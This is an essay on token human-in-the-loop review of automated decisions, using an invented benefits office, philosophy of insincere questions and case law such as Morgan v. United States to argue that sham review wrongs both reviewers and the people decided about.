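# Token human-in-the-loop systems: the moral objections, and how to tell real human judgement from a facade

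## What a token human-in-the-loop system is

In a human-in-the-loop system, software does part of the work of a decision and a person gives input before the decision takes effect. For example, a bank's program scores a loan application and a clerk approves or refuses it, or a hospital's program marks a shadow on a scan and a radiologist decides whether to call the patient back. The reviewer is the person who gives this input, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the system and answers for its design. The person the decision is about (the applicant, the patient, the worker) rarely meets the reviewer and may not know that one exists.

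Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help train the model. AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task on a user's behalf, now combine these roles. They stop mid-task to ask for approval, which makes the user a reviewer whether or not she thinks of herself as one.

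In *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular decision made together with an algorithm, whether or not that person is useful. They chose this definition deliberately, because lawmakers regularly put people into automated processes without making sure that they can do the job. Some of the resulting arrangements are token reviews, which are presented as human judgement even though the reviewer never forms a judgement or the judgement has little or no effect.

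### Why organisations promise a reviewer

The obvious reason to involve a person is safety, because software makes mistakes that a person would spot. Michigan's unemployment agency ran a program called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began to take money from the wages and tax refunds of those who did not reply, all without human involvement. A later audit, which Crootof and colleagues cite, found that 93% of these fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% when a person had reviewed the case. After a class-action lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every fraud determination. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a high error rate. Even so, the gap helps explain why adding a reviewer seems like the natural fix.

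Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection regulation, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. On the face of it, a decision is no longer solely automated once a person is involved. The EU's AI Act goes further and requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that police forces and employers use. These duties do not apply yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU has moved their start from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Governments have also required human oversight of their own algorithms. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can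 oversee algorithms effectively.

The third reason is trust. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reviews a 2020 German experiment in which Starke and Lünich found that people saw AI in public administration as more legitimate when it supported human decision-makers than when it replaced them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which respondents were also more open to AI helping with some high-stakes decisions than to AI making them. But only 34% would let it help with hiring even if it did not make the final call, and only 26% would let it help with parole. Deployers have noticed this preference for human decisions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the main British working-age benefit, for closer examination. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select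 Universal Credit Reviews* reports a spokesperson's promise that a member of staff would always make the decision on the selected cases. The promise does not specify how long the member of staff will have or what she will see.

A deployer who wants safety has a reason to find out whether the reviewer catches errors. One who wants to avoid Article 22, or to reassure the public, may get much of the benefit from the reviewer's mere presence, at least until a court or a journalist investigates. Some people are in the loop for reasons that have little to do with judging. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including a "friction" role, in which the human slows the process down, and a "warm body" role, in which the human is there to preserve a job. A reviewer whose stated purpose is to slow things down, and who does so, is not a token, but the arrangement becomes a problem if the deployer promises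 judgement.

### A program that stops to ask

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) models what happens when software consults a person, which helps show where a promise of judgement can fail. The model comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what step-by-step procedures can and cannot work out. In that theory, an "oracle machine" is a procedure that runs on its own until it reaches a marked point, where it stops, passes a question to an outside source and continues from the answer. The theory places no conditions on how the source reaches its answer. In the paper's model, the source is a person, and each point at which the computation stops to ask is a query.

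Chiodo and colleagues call the human an "oracle", meaning a person whose answers the developer cannot know in advance. The person need not be wise, and may be wrong, exhausted, or flipping a coin each morning to choose that day's moral compass. If the developer did know the answer, she could write it into the program and leave the person out. Chiodo and colleagues draw a conclusion that matters for token review, which is that the machine must treat any answer as true to some extent, because a program that gave the answers no weight could learn nothing by asking. They do allow for cases in which law or morality requires a human answer that a machine could have produced just as well. The person's contribution is then a moral one, but the decision still needs it.

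The model focuses on the procedure around the reviewer. It covers every path that the program could take, with a branch at each query. In the paper's terms, a query is real only if different answers lead to different sets of possible outcomes. Chiodo and colleagues sort human-in-the-loop systems into three set-ups by the number of real queries, and they illustrate each with a program that plans a car journey.

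In a stop-only role, which they call trivial monitoring, there are no real queries. For example, a driver enters a starting point and a destination, and the program produces one route, which she can take or ignore. Ignoring it amounts to switching the program off, and she cannot get a different route. They still regard the power to halt as a crucial safety role, and the emergency brake on a train shows why. But the power is narrow, because stopping the machine leaves the person with no result.

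In the next case, the human makes a single choice at the end. The program offers several routes with labels such as "fastest", "most fuel efficient" or "passes fuel stations regularly", and the driver picks one, which becomes the final output.

The last set-up is a repeated exchange. The driver begins with "I want to visit my sibling". The program asks when she is travelling, when she needs to arrive, what she has to bring and whether anyone is coming along, computing a little between questions. Earlier answers determine later questions, so a form filled in at the start could not replace the conversation, and nobody can say beforehand how many questions there will be. Instead of a driving route, the program may suggest the train because traffic is bad, a different day closer to the sibling's birthday, or staying at home because of the weather. Chiodo and colleagues prefer this set-up where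 it is feasible, because the person has more influence and each question reveals something about what the machine is doing at that moment.

Counting the questions a system asks is a poor way to tell whether its human role is token. Suppose the planner asks the driver a fixed list of 20 yes-or-no questions and then computes a route. That looks like a conversation, but mathematically it is close to one choice from a list with an entry for every combination of answers, which comes to more than a million entries. The difference is slight in the formal model, but almost anyone can answer 20 questions and nobody can read a million options. So a system's structure shows how much an answer could affect the result, but not whether a person could sensibly give that answer.

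Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead base their main distinction on what happens if the person does nothing. If the system cannot reach a decision without her, they call her contribution a gate. If it goes ahead by default and she can only step in, they call it a switch. A computer that acts only if the human approves has a gate, while one that acts unless the human vetoes within a set time has a switch. Baum and Laux class a compulsory sign-off on one finished route as a gate, and so as a proper case of a human in the loop, while for Chiodo and colleagues the same person has a stop-only role. Both descriptions are correct. A decision can require a signature that has no influence on its content, so a compulsory signature is weak evidence of human judgement.

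### An invented benefits office

An invented benefits office illustrates the distinctions. It handles 1,000 claims a day and employs one reviewer, who works eight hours. Software reads each claim and gives it a score from 0 to 100, and the office pays every claim with a final score of 60 or above. Before the software closes a claim, it shows the reviewer a question: "Is this claimant in real need?" A yes adds 5 points to the score, and a no leaves it unchanged. The office tells claimants that a member of staff considers every claim.

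This system doesn't fit neatly into any of the three set-ups. The reviewer answers only once, and the software uses her answer in a final calculation that determines the outcome. She doesn't choose the outcome herself, unlike the driver with several routes. Chiodo and colleagues mention this pattern as one of many between a single choice at the end and a repeated exchange, but leave it aside. It deserves attention in practice because it is easy to build and the software takes the last step. The reviewer's view of a claimant's need can affect the outcome only through those 5 points.

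### Two ways for a review to become token

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view of their own, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds in *Human rights in the loop* (2026) that reviewers must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's condition is about forming a judgement and Crick's is mostly about acting on it, so a review can meet either condition and fail the other.

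In a failure of effect, the person makes a judgement, but the system discards or reverses it. In the invented benefits office, this would happen if the software stored the reviewer's answer in a field that no later step reads. She could spend all day reading letters about rent arrears and illness without changing a single payment. This could be an accident, for example if a programmer changed the scoring formula and forgot the field. Chiodo and colleagues also consider a system that inverts the answer, so that a yes counts against the claimant. Her answers would then affect the outcome, so checking only whether they made a difference would not reveal the failure.

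The invented office falls somewhere between a system in which the reviewer's answer counts and one in which the program never reads it. Its software does use the reviewer's yes, but a yes shifts the score by only 5 points on a scale of 100. If a claimant's score is far from the cutoff, the reviewer's opinion changes nothing.

The other failure comes earlier, when the reviewer's judgement would count but she has no real chance to form one. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call this "fictional human oversight" and say that such a reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. She then rubber-stamps the machine's output, approving it without judging it, and she may do so without any sense of shirking. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence, is enough to cause this, and so is repetition.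 Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among users of AI agents, who get so many permission requests that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. In the invented office, where one reviewer handles 1,000 claims, it would be surprising if she formed a considered view of each claimant's need.

Authority fits a little awkwardly in Kasneci and Kasneci's list. A reviewer whose manager overturns every objection she raises may have all the time and evidence she needs, and may judge very well, but her objections never change the outcome. Her case belongs with the failure of effect, because the manager discards her answer just as a line of code might.

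A reviewer who judges honestly but whose answer the system discards has a grievance, and Chiodo and colleagues call such a design at worst disingenuous and unethical. A reviewer who clicks through claims she had no time to read can object instead that the deployer put her in that position. In both cases the claimant loses out, because she was promised a judgement that either did not happen or did not count.

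The two kinds of system differ even more in how they can be detected. An auditor can detect a discarded answer without watching the reviewer, by changing her yes to a no on one claim, leaving everything else the same, and seeing whether the result changes. This test can't detect rubber-stamping, because the program does use the rubber-stamping reviewer's answer. To detect that, the auditor has to look at the reviewer's working conditions and results, such as how many minutes she has, what evidence she sees, how often she departs from the machine's recommendation, and whether she notices a planted case with a known error.

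Fixing one of these failures does not help with the other. Giving the reviewer in the invented office an hour for every claim would only waste more of her time if her answers still had no effect. If her answers settled every claim but she had to keep working at the present pace, rushed guesses would decide who gets paid.

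## Why asking and ignoring the answer wrongs the person asked

In the invented benefits office, a reviewer whose answers went into an unread field would judge claims all day without affecting any decision. Chiodo and colleagues write that when developers ask a person something that seems important and then don't use the answer, it is at best a "terrible oversight" and at worst completely disingenuous and unethical. They call it completely immoral to deliberately design the machine to work against the answer.

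The claim that asking people and ignoring their answers wrongs them comes with hardly any argument, only a few sentences in an appendix on how hard it is to tell one kind of human-in-the-loop system from another. Most readers will probably agree with it anyway, but someone who has to judge a real system needs the reasons, because they determine which cases the claim covers. It isn't obvious that it covers a programmer who forgot a field, or a reviewer who knows that her clicks have no effect and doesn't mind.

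### What makes a question sincere

The usual starting point is the philosopher John Searle's theory of speech acts, which are things people do by speaking, such as promising, ordering or asking. Searle treats a question as a kind of request, an attempt to get the other person to answer. Acts like these express a state of mind, and they are sincere if the speaker is in that state. A promise expresses an intention to do what was promised, and a question expresses a wish for the answer, normally because the speaker wants to know it.

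Flamini (2026), in *On asking*, builds on Searle and separates whether an utterance is a real question from whether it is a sincere one. He draws on a survey in which the philosopher Lani Watson asked thousands of people whether short scenes contained a question. In one scene, a teacher passes a colleague she dislikes and mutters "morning, how are you", with no interest in how he is. Of the respondents, 54% thought the scene contained no question and 38% thought it did. Flamini's explanation is that she isn't trying to get an answer. By that standard the benefits office does ask a real question, since the software holds each claim open until the reviewer clicks yes or no.

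Flamini holds that a sincere asker must also want the answer for a particular reason, either to settle a question that is open in her own mind or to open it in someone else's. This is less demanding than it sounds. In another of Watson's scenes, Sarah, a vegetarian, looks up local butchers on Google for a friend. She isn't curious about butchers, but she asks sincerely because she wants to settle the matter on her friend's behalf. Office staff routinely ask questions on others' behalf in this way. Sarah also puts ten pencils on a table, takes two away and asks a pupil how many are left. She knows the answer, but her question is still sincere if she wants the pupil to work it out or, as Searle allowed, if she wants to find out whether he knows. The same applies to planted cases, where the office already has the right answer and wants to learn whether the reviewer will catch the error.

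A sincere asker can also reject the answer. If a manager reads the reviewer's note, thinks it over and refuses the claim anyway, he has asked sincerely and disagreed. In the office with the unread field, the score has already determined who gets paid, and no one will ever look at what the reviewer clicked.

Chiodo and colleagues leave out the argument that asking the reviewer and ignoring her answer wrongs her. When the office asks her whether a claimant is in real need, it leads her to believe that someone wants her view and will take it into account. So she reads the letter, weighs it, and accepts the discomfort of answering no about a person who may be desperate. If nobody is going to consider her answer, the office has used a false belief to get her effort and her moral judgement. That wrongs her even if every payment decision is correct.

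Sincerity in Searle's sense isn't quite enough to put this right, though. Suppose the office keeps her answers to train next year's software. Somebody now wants her answers to be accurate, so the question passes Searle's test and arguably Flamini's too. But she still believes she is helping to decide this claim, when in fact she is labelling data. The office owes it to her either to use her answer as the question led her to expect or to tell her about the other use.

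### Askers who do not care about the answer

In 1986 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt published an essay on bullshit, by which he meant talk from someone who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Questions are neither true nor false, so Whitcomb, in *Bullshit Questions*, looks instead at whether the asker cares if the answer he gets is true. One of his examples is a jaded attorney whose clients have lied to him about their innocence so often that he no longer cares what they tell him, but who still asks each new client whether she is innocent. Another is a philosopher who asks a question after a talk only to look clever and doesn't care about the answer.

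Both characters can appear in review systems. The attorney asks out of routine, like an office that keeps a question on the screen long after anyone has used the answers. The clever philosopher asks for an audience, and a deployer who adds a review step to have something to show a regulator is doing much the same.

Whitcomb also tells a story about a bombastic speaker who learns, the day after his speech, that the people who asked him questions didn't care about his answers. He feels manipulated and disrespected, seeks them out and berates them. Whitcomb considers this hypocritical because the speaker had been bullshitting too. But if he hadn't been, his complaint would stand, so a reviewer who has answered honestly can make the same complaint without hypocrisy.

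"Disingenuous" is a safer word than "lie" for the office's question, "Is this claimant in real need?" In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) found that ordinary speakers do call some questions lies, such as "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" from a speaker who knows that John doesn't. Participants classed such questions as lies even when they could choose "misleading" or "deceiving" instead, and rated them only slightly lower as lies than flat false statements. The office would be asking a question of this kind if its screen read "How many points should your assessment add?" while the software added none. Its actual question contains no such falsehood, only a pretence of interest, a kind of insincerity that Viebahn and colleagues describe but didn't test.

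Robinson, Alfano and Astola (2025), in *Is this a bullshit question?*, turn Whitcomb's idea into a definition with four conditions:

- The utterance has the grammatical form of a question.
- The speaker doesn't care whether the answer is true, or in some cases whether any answer comes.
- The speaker means to do something other than ask by means of it.
- The speaker means to obscure, from some audience and at least to some extent, what that other thing is or that it is going on at all.

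The last condition excludes "Can you shut the door?", because nobody is trying to hide that this question is a request. It includes a boss who says "Is anyone available to take the opening shift tomorrow?" and, when a worker asks whether that is an order, replies that he was just asking. He wanted the question to have the effect of an order while still being able to deny that he had given one.

Suppose the managers of the office with the unread field know that no one reads it. The sentence on the screen is a question. No one will look at the answers, so no one can care whether they are right. The office uses the click for something other than finding out about the claimant. It can tell claimants that a member of staff considered their case, and it has a record to show a court that the decision wasn't solely automated. The office hides this, because the click is useful only while claimants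 and courts believe that it affects the decision. All four conditions of the definition therefore hold. The definition requires only that the speaker obscure things from some audience, which need not be the reviewer. Even if she knew everything, the question would still qualify because the claimants don't.

The office as first described is different, because there the reviewer's yes adds 5 points, which can lift a claimant from 57 to 62 and get him paid. An office that set up its scoring this way must care at least a little whether she is right. It may well exaggerate how much she matters, but that is a different fault from not caring.

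Robinson and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which an app asks whether the user accepts its terms of service. The software company doesn't expect anyone to have read the terms. It asks for legal cover, so that if challenged later it can maintain that it really wanted informed consent. Robinson and colleagues treat the case as borderline, because anyone can read the terms and nobody is really deceived about what they are agreeing to. A reviewer who is there to get a deployer out of Article 22 is in a similar position. But an app user who clicks "no" doesn't get the app, so she has at least a stop-only role, while the reviewer's "no" stops nothing. The reviewer has also done the reading, whereas the app user has usually formed no judgement and lost only a few seconds.

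### Five grounds for calling it wrong

Robinson and colleagues argue on five grounds that bullshit questions are pro tanto wrong, meaning wrong unless something outweighs the wrong. Their examples come mostly from politics, small talk and seminars, and not all of the grounds apply in a benefits office.

Of the five grounds for objecting, disrespect holds up best. Robinson and colleagues describe the person who answers as an epistemic agent, someone who can collect evidence, draw inferences and offer testimony that others take up. The bullshit questioner uses her as a mere prop. This closely fits the reviewer, because the office needs a person at the desk but not her judgement, so any employee with a login would do. The objection doesn't depend on how the payments turn out or on whether she ever learns that her answers are ignored, and it is the only one that treats her as the person wronged.

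They also hold that such questions tend to thwart inquiry. A loaded question in a debate does so directly, by distracting everyone from the subject. The office's question doesn't change the software's result, but it thwarts inquiry indirectly, because an office that believes it already has a human check is unlikely to build one and so goes on not finding out who is in need. That is a serious harm, but an office with good audits elsewhere would avoid it.

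Another objection concerns the asker's character. Robinson and colleagues borrow the term "epistemic insouciance" from the philosopher Quassim Cassam for a settled indifference to truth and evidence, which they count as a vice. They accept that not every bullshit question expresses this trait. The objection applies to an office that knows the field goes unread and doesn't care, but not to a programmer who made a mistake.

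They also describe what they call malaise, in which people who meet many insincere questions come to expect them and stop taking questions seriously. In a review system, a reviewer who works out that her answers have no effect has no reason to keep reading the letters, so she stops exercising judgement too. If the office later repairs the field, her answers will start to count after she has learned not to read the letters.

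The remaining objection to bullshit questions is that gullible audiences may mistake them for real ones and start dangerous inquiries of their own. Robinson and colleagues have in mind the man who walked into a Washington pizzeria with a rifle in December 2016 to investigate questions that conspiracy theorists had raised about it. Nothing like this happens in a benefits office, and the case against token review does not need this objection.

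On their account, how wrong it is to ask a question and ignore the answer depends partly on what is at stake. Asking a stranger's star sign in a bar without caring about the reply is close to harmless. Asking with the same indifference whether someone needs money for rent is seriously wrong, and the office does it 1,000 times a day.

### From a forgotten field to a reversed answer

Two of the four conditions concern the speaker's intent, so they don't cover the milder end of Chiodo and colleagues' scale. A programmer who accidentally drops the reviewer's field while rewriting the scoring formula isn't hiding anything, and he wanted her answer to count. A defender of the office can fairly call him careless rather than deceitful, and the charge should change accordingly. Whoever sets up a standing question has a duty to make sure the answers reach the process they are meant to inform, because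 the person answering usually can't check. The error also wastes 2,000 hours of the reviewer's attention over 250 working days, as she enters 250,000 answers in a field that nobody reads. Changing one answer on a test claim could have exposed the fault on the first day.

This kind of carelessness comes from the belief that a problem would be human error and so not the company's responsibility. Chiodo and colleagues report that one of them heard versions of this claim several times while advising more than 25 AI startups on ethics between 2020 and 2022, though this is one adviser's recollection, without a count. A developer who thinks this way will test the formula thoroughly but never check whether the reviewer's answer reaches it.

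An oversight stops being one when the people responsible learn of it and leave it in place. Suppose someone in the office discovers that the reviewer's answers go into a field that is never read. She tells her manager, who decides that the repair can wait until next year. The code hasn't changed, but the office now asks the reviewer questions knowing that no one will use her answers, and lets her go on believing otherwise. In a real case, then, it matters a great deal when someone first reported the fault and what happened next.

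Reversing a reviewer's answer is worse than discarding it, because it makes her harm the person she is trying to help. Suppose the software subtracts 5 points for a yes. A claimant has 62 points, and the office will pay him if the reviewer clicks no. She is moved by his letter and clicks yes, so his score falls to 57 and he gets nothing. If the software had discarded her answer, she would only have failed to help him.

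Chiodo and colleagues don't mention another difference between discarding a reviewer's answers and reversing them. If she learns that her answers are being reversed, she can click no for everyone she wants to help, whereas learning that they are discarded doesn't make them count. Deliberate reversal therefore depends on deceiving her in a way that discarding doesn't, which is probably the best justification for reserving their harsher verdict for reversal by design. A programmer who accidentally types a minus sign has committed an oversight, even though the harm to the claimant is the same.

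All of this assumes that somebody is asking. The asker is the person or organisation behind the software. Software can't want an answer or fail to want one, which might seem to make sincerity irrelevant, but an office can use software to ask insincerely, just as it can use a printed form dishonestly. In Chiodo and colleagues' model, the developer builds the procedure that stops to ask. Robinson and colleagues name the software company as the questioner in the app example. In the benefits office, the asker is the deployer, who chose the question, runs the system and made the promise to claimants.

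It is hard to judge whether a deployer asks sincerely, because a deployer is many people. The designer who wrote the question may have meant it, the programmer who changed the formula may never have seen the screen, and the manager who promised claimants a human decision may know about neither the question nor the change. The organisation can therefore keep putting a question that nobody means, even though no individual is insincere. One practical test is whether anyone would notice if the reviewer answered at random for a month, since if no one would, nobody is really asking. The same test works for AI agents that compose their own requests for approval. No person wrote the particular question, but the deployer decided that the agent should stop for approval and what should happen to the reply.

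### What people do when nobody listens

Psychologists and economists have studied whether people mind being ignored and what they do about it, but mostly in cases where other people ignore them. They use the word "voice" for the chance to state an opinion before someone else decides. *How voice shapes reactions to impartial decision makers* (2013) reports an economic experiment in which having voice made subordinates kinder to the authority afterwards, whatever it had decided. This gives an unscrupulous deployer a motive to ask reviewers for opinions it will ignore, because asking creates goodwill even when the decision goes the other way, presumably for as long as the reviewers believe that someone listened.

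Gerdien de Vries, Karen Jehn and Bart Terwel looked at what happens when that belief weakens. They studied "pseudo voice", which means inviting people's input with no intention of considering it. In *If you have no intention of considering employee suggestions, then don't ask* (LSE Business Review, 2015), de Vries suggests that a manager might do this because the organisation expects consultation but the manager would rather decide alone. A deployer who is legally required to have a human reviewer but doesn't want one is in the same position.

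De Vries and colleagues surveyed employees of a Dutch healthcare organisation. Its top management invited 325 employees to take part, and 137 did, 121 of them women. The employees rated, on seven-point scales, how much opportunity they had to influence decisions, how far their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up with ideas, and how much conflict there was in their team. Among employees with the opportunity to speak, those who thought their manager disregarded them spoke up less than those who felt heard. Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict. De Vries and colleagues suggest that frustrated people who can't safely take it out on their boss take it out on each other.

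The survey can't establish that explanation, or even the direction of causation. Managers may stop listening to staff who rarely say anything, and people in an unhappy team may rate everything poorly. The questions were about whether managers used staff input, so they don't distinguish a manager who pretended to listen from one who listened and disagreed. The comparison is also with staff whose managers did listen, so it gives no reason to think that a sham consultation leaves people worse off than no consultation. A survey is also an odd way to study this subject, because de Vries herself expects disillusioned employees to delete surveys or fill them in with false information. More than half of those invited didn't answer.

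Fourteen managers filled in a similar survey and reported slightly more disregard for staff input than the staff did, 2.50 against 2.08 on average. De Vries concludes that employees "were more frequently deceived than they thought". A difference of less than half a point near the bottom of the scale, with only 14 managers, is weak evidence for that, though the direction is interesting because one might expect managers to understate their own disregard.

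Experiments on advice come closer to the reviewer's situation, because an adviser gives a judgement on a particular matter. *Seeker beware* (Blunden, Logg and colleagues, 2019) reports, across nine studies, that advisers penalise people who ask for their advice and then disregard it, and that experts react most strongly. In an interview with the Kogod School of Business, *Why Ignoring Advice Damages Trust at Work*, Hayley Blunden says that advisers feel less close to the person, take offence and are less willing to advise again. They think the person less warm and less competent. They also feel less effective themselves, which may be why the reaction is strongest among experts, who "have further to fall". An earlier poster on the same project, *Seeker Beware* (Blunden, Gino and colleagues, 2016), describes one of the methods, which asked people to recall a time when someone sought their advice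 and then did or didn't follow it. People are likely to recall the occasions that still bother them.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since been accused of fabricating data in other work, which she denies. On Many Co-Authors' *Living #33*, a page where her collaborators record where their data came from, the other four authors each state that she took no part in collecting data for any of the eight studies listed.

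The advisers in these experiments took offence because someone didn't follow their advice, though many of the people who asked may have weighed it carefully first. Offence is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone has done wrong. A reviewer may resent a manager who considered her view and rejected it, as he was entitled to do, yet be content in an office that never reads what she enters. A deployer can learn from the experiments what to expect once reviewers find out they were ignored, but not whether it wronged them before that.

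### Pay and open secrets

This applies to employees as well as volunteers. An employer may overrule its staff, and a wage does a good deal to make up for wasted effort, but it doesn't entitle the office to mislead a reviewer about what her effort is for. If the office had offered her a job clicking a button that does nothing, she could have taken it or refused, and many people would take it. Instead, she accepted a job judging claims, and she may end up taking the blame for the decisions too.

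People seem to mind having their advice ignored even when they are paid for it. Blunden reports that in one study over half of the financial advisers had ended a relationship with a client who ignored their advice. They may also have had commercial reasons, since a client who ignores advice and loses money is a liability. A reviewer with a salary and a manager can't drop a client so easily, and would find it easier to stop reviewing carefully.

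The other defence is that everyone knows the review is a formality. Whitcomb discusses a similar case under the name of bald-faced bullshit. In a bull session, one friend might ask another about the biggest fish he ever caught, when both know that neither cares whether the answer is true. Nobody is deceived, but Whitcomb holds that the asker still misrepresents himself, only openly. This is harmless among friends, who can change the subject. A reviewer who knows that her clicks have no effect can't complain that the office deceived her, but she can complain that her job now consists of acting out a judgement for other people to rely on.

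The defence that everyone knows the review is a formality also usually overstates how many people know. If the 14 Dutch managers are any guide, staff may know less than their managers about how little staff views count. Claimants know even less, because the office has told them that a member of staff considers every claim. The office could make the formality open by telling claimants what the click does, but it would then have to withdraw that assurance.

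## Why it wrongs the people decided about and puts blame in the wrong place

Claimants at the invented benefits office never see the reviewer's screen. They send in a letter about rent or illness and later receive a decision. Ji points out in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) that most writing about human oversight focuses more on the professional who uses the system than on the person subject to her judgement. The claimant has his own complaints, which would still be valid even if the reviewer knew that her clicks did nothing and was content with her wage.

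### Being heard by whoever decides

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Susienka argues that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, even if a machine would always reach the same conclusion as human experts. Her main examples are a judge sentencing a defendant and a doctor treating a patient. She relies on Stephen Darwall's idea of recognition respect, which people are entitled to because they are moral agents. She argues that showing this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight" of the decision. That person must endorse the judgement for this particular defendant or patient, knowing how it will affect their life, instead of reporting a result. She thinks AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

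On Susienka's account, the same person must both take in the case and own the decision. In the office with the unread field, the reviewer may read every letter with sympathy, but she decides nothing. If the office acted on her clicks but kept the present pace, she would decide each claim in less than half a minute, without having taken it in.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar split in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). The Secretary of Agriculture had capped what agencies could charge for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards, which the law let him do only after a "full hearing". An examiner took the testimony, an acting secretary listened to the oral argument, and the Secretary signed the order. According to the agencies, he had neither heard nor read any of the evidence or argument and knew the case only from talking to his staff. On those allegations, the Court observed,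 the official who heard the argument took no responsibility for the order, and the Secretary took responsibility without having heard it. The Court stated the rule that "the one who decides must hear" and sent the case back so that the agencies could try to prove their allegation.

This is less strict than it sounds. The Court allowed examiners to collect evidence, subordinates to sift and analyse it, and the parties to argue in writing, but it required the person who decides to weigh the evidence. By that standard, a benefits reviewer could work from a summary prepared by software, as long as she then appraised its contents.

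The case came back two years later, with testimony about what the Secretary had done. The record held about 10,000 pages of oral evidence and over 1,000 pages of statistics. He had read parts of it to get the general sense, and had read the agencies' briefs at home. He had then adopted, with a few changes to the rates, 180 findings drafted by the bureau of his department that had run the case against the agencies. He called the order his "own independent reactions" to the bureau's findings. Many people who review machine recommendations would probably describe their work the same way.

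In *Morgan v. United States* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to probe the Secretary of Agriculture's mental processes and assumed that he had understood the evidence well enough. It still struck down his order setting rates, chiefly because the market agencies did not see the findings until the order arrived and so had no chance to contest them. When the government asked for a rehearing, the Court added that the Secretary had not reached the findings by considering the evidence himself. It expressed no opinion on whether the rates were right.

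Both rulings interpret a statute that required a hearing, so they don't establish that a benefits claimant is owed one, but they help clarify what a hearing consists of. It is hard to prove or disprove that an official paid attention, but easy to find out whether the person affected could see and answer the case against him. A claimant at the invented office sees neither his score nor the question on the reviewer's screen.

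A defender of the office can reply that the claimant wants his rent paid, and that if the software gets as many claims right as a careful official would, he cannot name anything he has lost. The reply is stronger if the software makes fewer mistakes, say 40 in the day's 1,000 claims where careful officials would make 60. Insisting on officials would then produce 20 more wrong decisions a day, and knowing that somebody bore the moral weight would be little comfort to the people affected. Susienka concedes part of this, accepting that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered and that people who have faced bias from officials may prefer one.

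But people seem to want more than accuracy. If a judge signs, without reading it, a sentence that a clerk drafted, many people would think the defendant has a complaint, even if she would have chosen exactly that sentence herself. The intuition fades as decisions become more routine, and hardly anyone feels slighted when a program calculates a tax refund. A benefits claim may or may not be routine. Checking an income against a threshold is arithmetic, but careful officials will disagree about who is "in real need", and nobody can say that software answers that question accurately until somebody has settled what counts as need. Susienka adds that people who have to apply a rule to particular cases keep asking whether the rule is a good one. An office that hands the cases to software loses some of that questioning, and the loss won't show up in its error rate.

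The appeal to accuracy also doesn't justify the office's false assurance that someone read the claimant's letter. Susienka's argument, if it works, counts against any office that automates its decisions, openly or not, because the claimant gets no recognition either way. Pretending does further damage, because a claimant who believes that someone read his letter and still refused him has a reason to give up. If he knew that only a formula had processed the letter, he might send more documents or insist that a person look at it. Even if the office rarely makes mistakes, his refusal could be one of them, and the false assurance makes him less likely to find out.

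So the claim to a human decision is strong for prison sentences and debatable for much of a benefits office's work, but the complaint about being misled applies to both. Adding a person who can override the machine may not meet Susienka's demand. She doubts that this person would override it often, given the pressure to conform and the savings the employer expects, and she thinks the arrangement still distances the decision-maker from the person affected.

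### Reassuring the public

People who never file a claim also rely on the office's assurance when they vote for the system or leave it alone. Green, who surveyed government policies requiring human oversight, thinks these policies do political harm because they "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026) and give agencies a loophole for avoiding accountability.

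Suppose, for example, that the office's software would refuse 50 entitled claimants a day on its own. The local council knows this, and approves the software only after the office offers to add a reviewer who will catch the mistakes. If she catches five a day, the other 45 still lose out, under a system the council would probably have rejected without her. When one of them complains, the office can point to her sign-off. The council has also stopped asking for better software, because it believes it has already dealt with the errors.

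This argument depends on the council being willing to reject the software. If the office would have bought it anyway, the reviewer makes five people a day better off. In Michigan's fraud cases, the error rate was lower where a person had been involved. A defender of oversight rules can fairly say that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. Green's objection is strongest where a system is approved only because review was promised.

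Wilson and colleagues call this kind of reassurance "humanwashing", after greenwashing, in which companies make their products look kinder to the environment than they are. They partly blame the word "loop". In robotics, sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to a motor, and the effects come back through the sensors. A person inside that loop can change what the machine does. In everyday speech, someone kept "in the loop" merely receives information and isn't expected to act on it. A deployer who says a decision system has a human in the loop suggests that the person has control, but they may have no more influence than someone copied into an email.

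Wilson and colleagues note that a proposed EU directive on AI liability, since withdrawn, did not cover systems in which a human played a role. This gave deployers an incentive to claim a human role without being explicit about it.

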